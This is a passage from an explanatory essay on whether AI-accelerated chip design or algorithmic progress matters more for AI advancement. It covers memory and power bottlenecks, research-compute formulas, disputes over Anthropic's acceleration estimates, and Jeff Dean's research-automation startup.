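The main argument for a slow loop is that chip production depends on things design software can't supply. A factory that is already full can't make more wafers just because a design arrives early. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, and special packaging to connect the memory to the processor. If suppliers can make enough processors for 1.2 million GPUs but enough memory for only a million, Nvidia can sell only a million, even if it designs the processor faster.

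Memory also limits how much energy a better circuit can save. Dally said that one multiply-add operation on 4-bit numbers uses about 10 femtojoules, while fetching the data from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much. If a chip fetches data once and uses it for 100 operations, the fetch uses 10,000 femtojoules and the arithmetic uses 1,000. An AI-designed arithmetic circuit that uses 25% less energy would then reduce the total by only about 2%.

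Dally's proposed remedy is to stack the memory directly on top of the GPU, so that data travel a much shorter distance. He expects this to give about ten times the bandwidth with less energy per bit. AI can help engineers explore such designs, as it does with other architectures. But manufacturers need time to learn to build the stacks reliably and in large numbers.

A shortage of power or factory space can also make chip design more valuable. If a data centre can't get more than a gigawatt of power, it can do more computing only by doing more work per watt. With Jalapeño's reported advantage over Nvidia's systems, the same site would do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much computing, provided the company could get enough chips. If factory space is scarce, smaller circuits let manufacturers fit more useful logic on each wafer.

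The chip production loop would eventually remove some of these limits by adding factories and power plants. It is probably the slowest of the three loops because it requires a lot of construction and equipment, and NVCell does almost nothing to speed it up.

### Do better algorithms matter more than better chips?

Recent evidence suggests that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to AI progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, could finish such a run in less than 12 days.

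The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, also credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Better algorithms can make a model more capable with the same amount of computing or less.

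Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. Those models came from a change in training methods, not a sudden improvement in chips, although they use a lot of computing power when they work through a problem.

Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the claim about algorithms, because researchers need computers to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The final training run may use only a small part of a company's computing power.

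Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two inputs combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With ten times as much labour (people and AI agents) and the same computing, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast, because the extra researchers would have to wait for their experiments. If new chips gave a company 20% more research computing, its software progress would speed up by 8.5%. The gain would be closer to 20% if AI agents did nearly all the research, since the better chips could also run 20% more agents. The hardware loop could become more important as AI takes over more of the work.

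Tadepalli uses this model to dispute METR's estimate that 80% of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. As AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing for their experiments, and allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument depends on what Anthropic was likely to do, so actual figures for its research computing would be a better test.

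Some algorithms also work well only with a lot of computing power. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a method that uses only part of a model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like progress in software would then depend on more computing power, and the software loop would slow down without it. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the size of their training runs doesn't change much in that time.

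Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year better algorithms make training six times as efficient, companies spend 1.5 times as much on computing, and better chips provide 1.4 times as much computing per dollar. Together these multiply effective computing by 12.6. If AI increased the rate of chip improvement by a quarter, the total would be 13.7, or 9% more. If AI instead increased the rate of algorithmic improvement by a quarter, the total would be 19.7, or 56% more than 12.6.

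Dean seems to have set similar priorities. In August 2026 he left Google to found the startup Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. It has since raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The Chinese outlet Yicai reported that the company plans to improve its own machine learning algorithms first and turn to chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials later (刘, 2026, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*). People will still help choose the experiments at first because, according to Le, models are not yet very good at coming up with truly new ideas.
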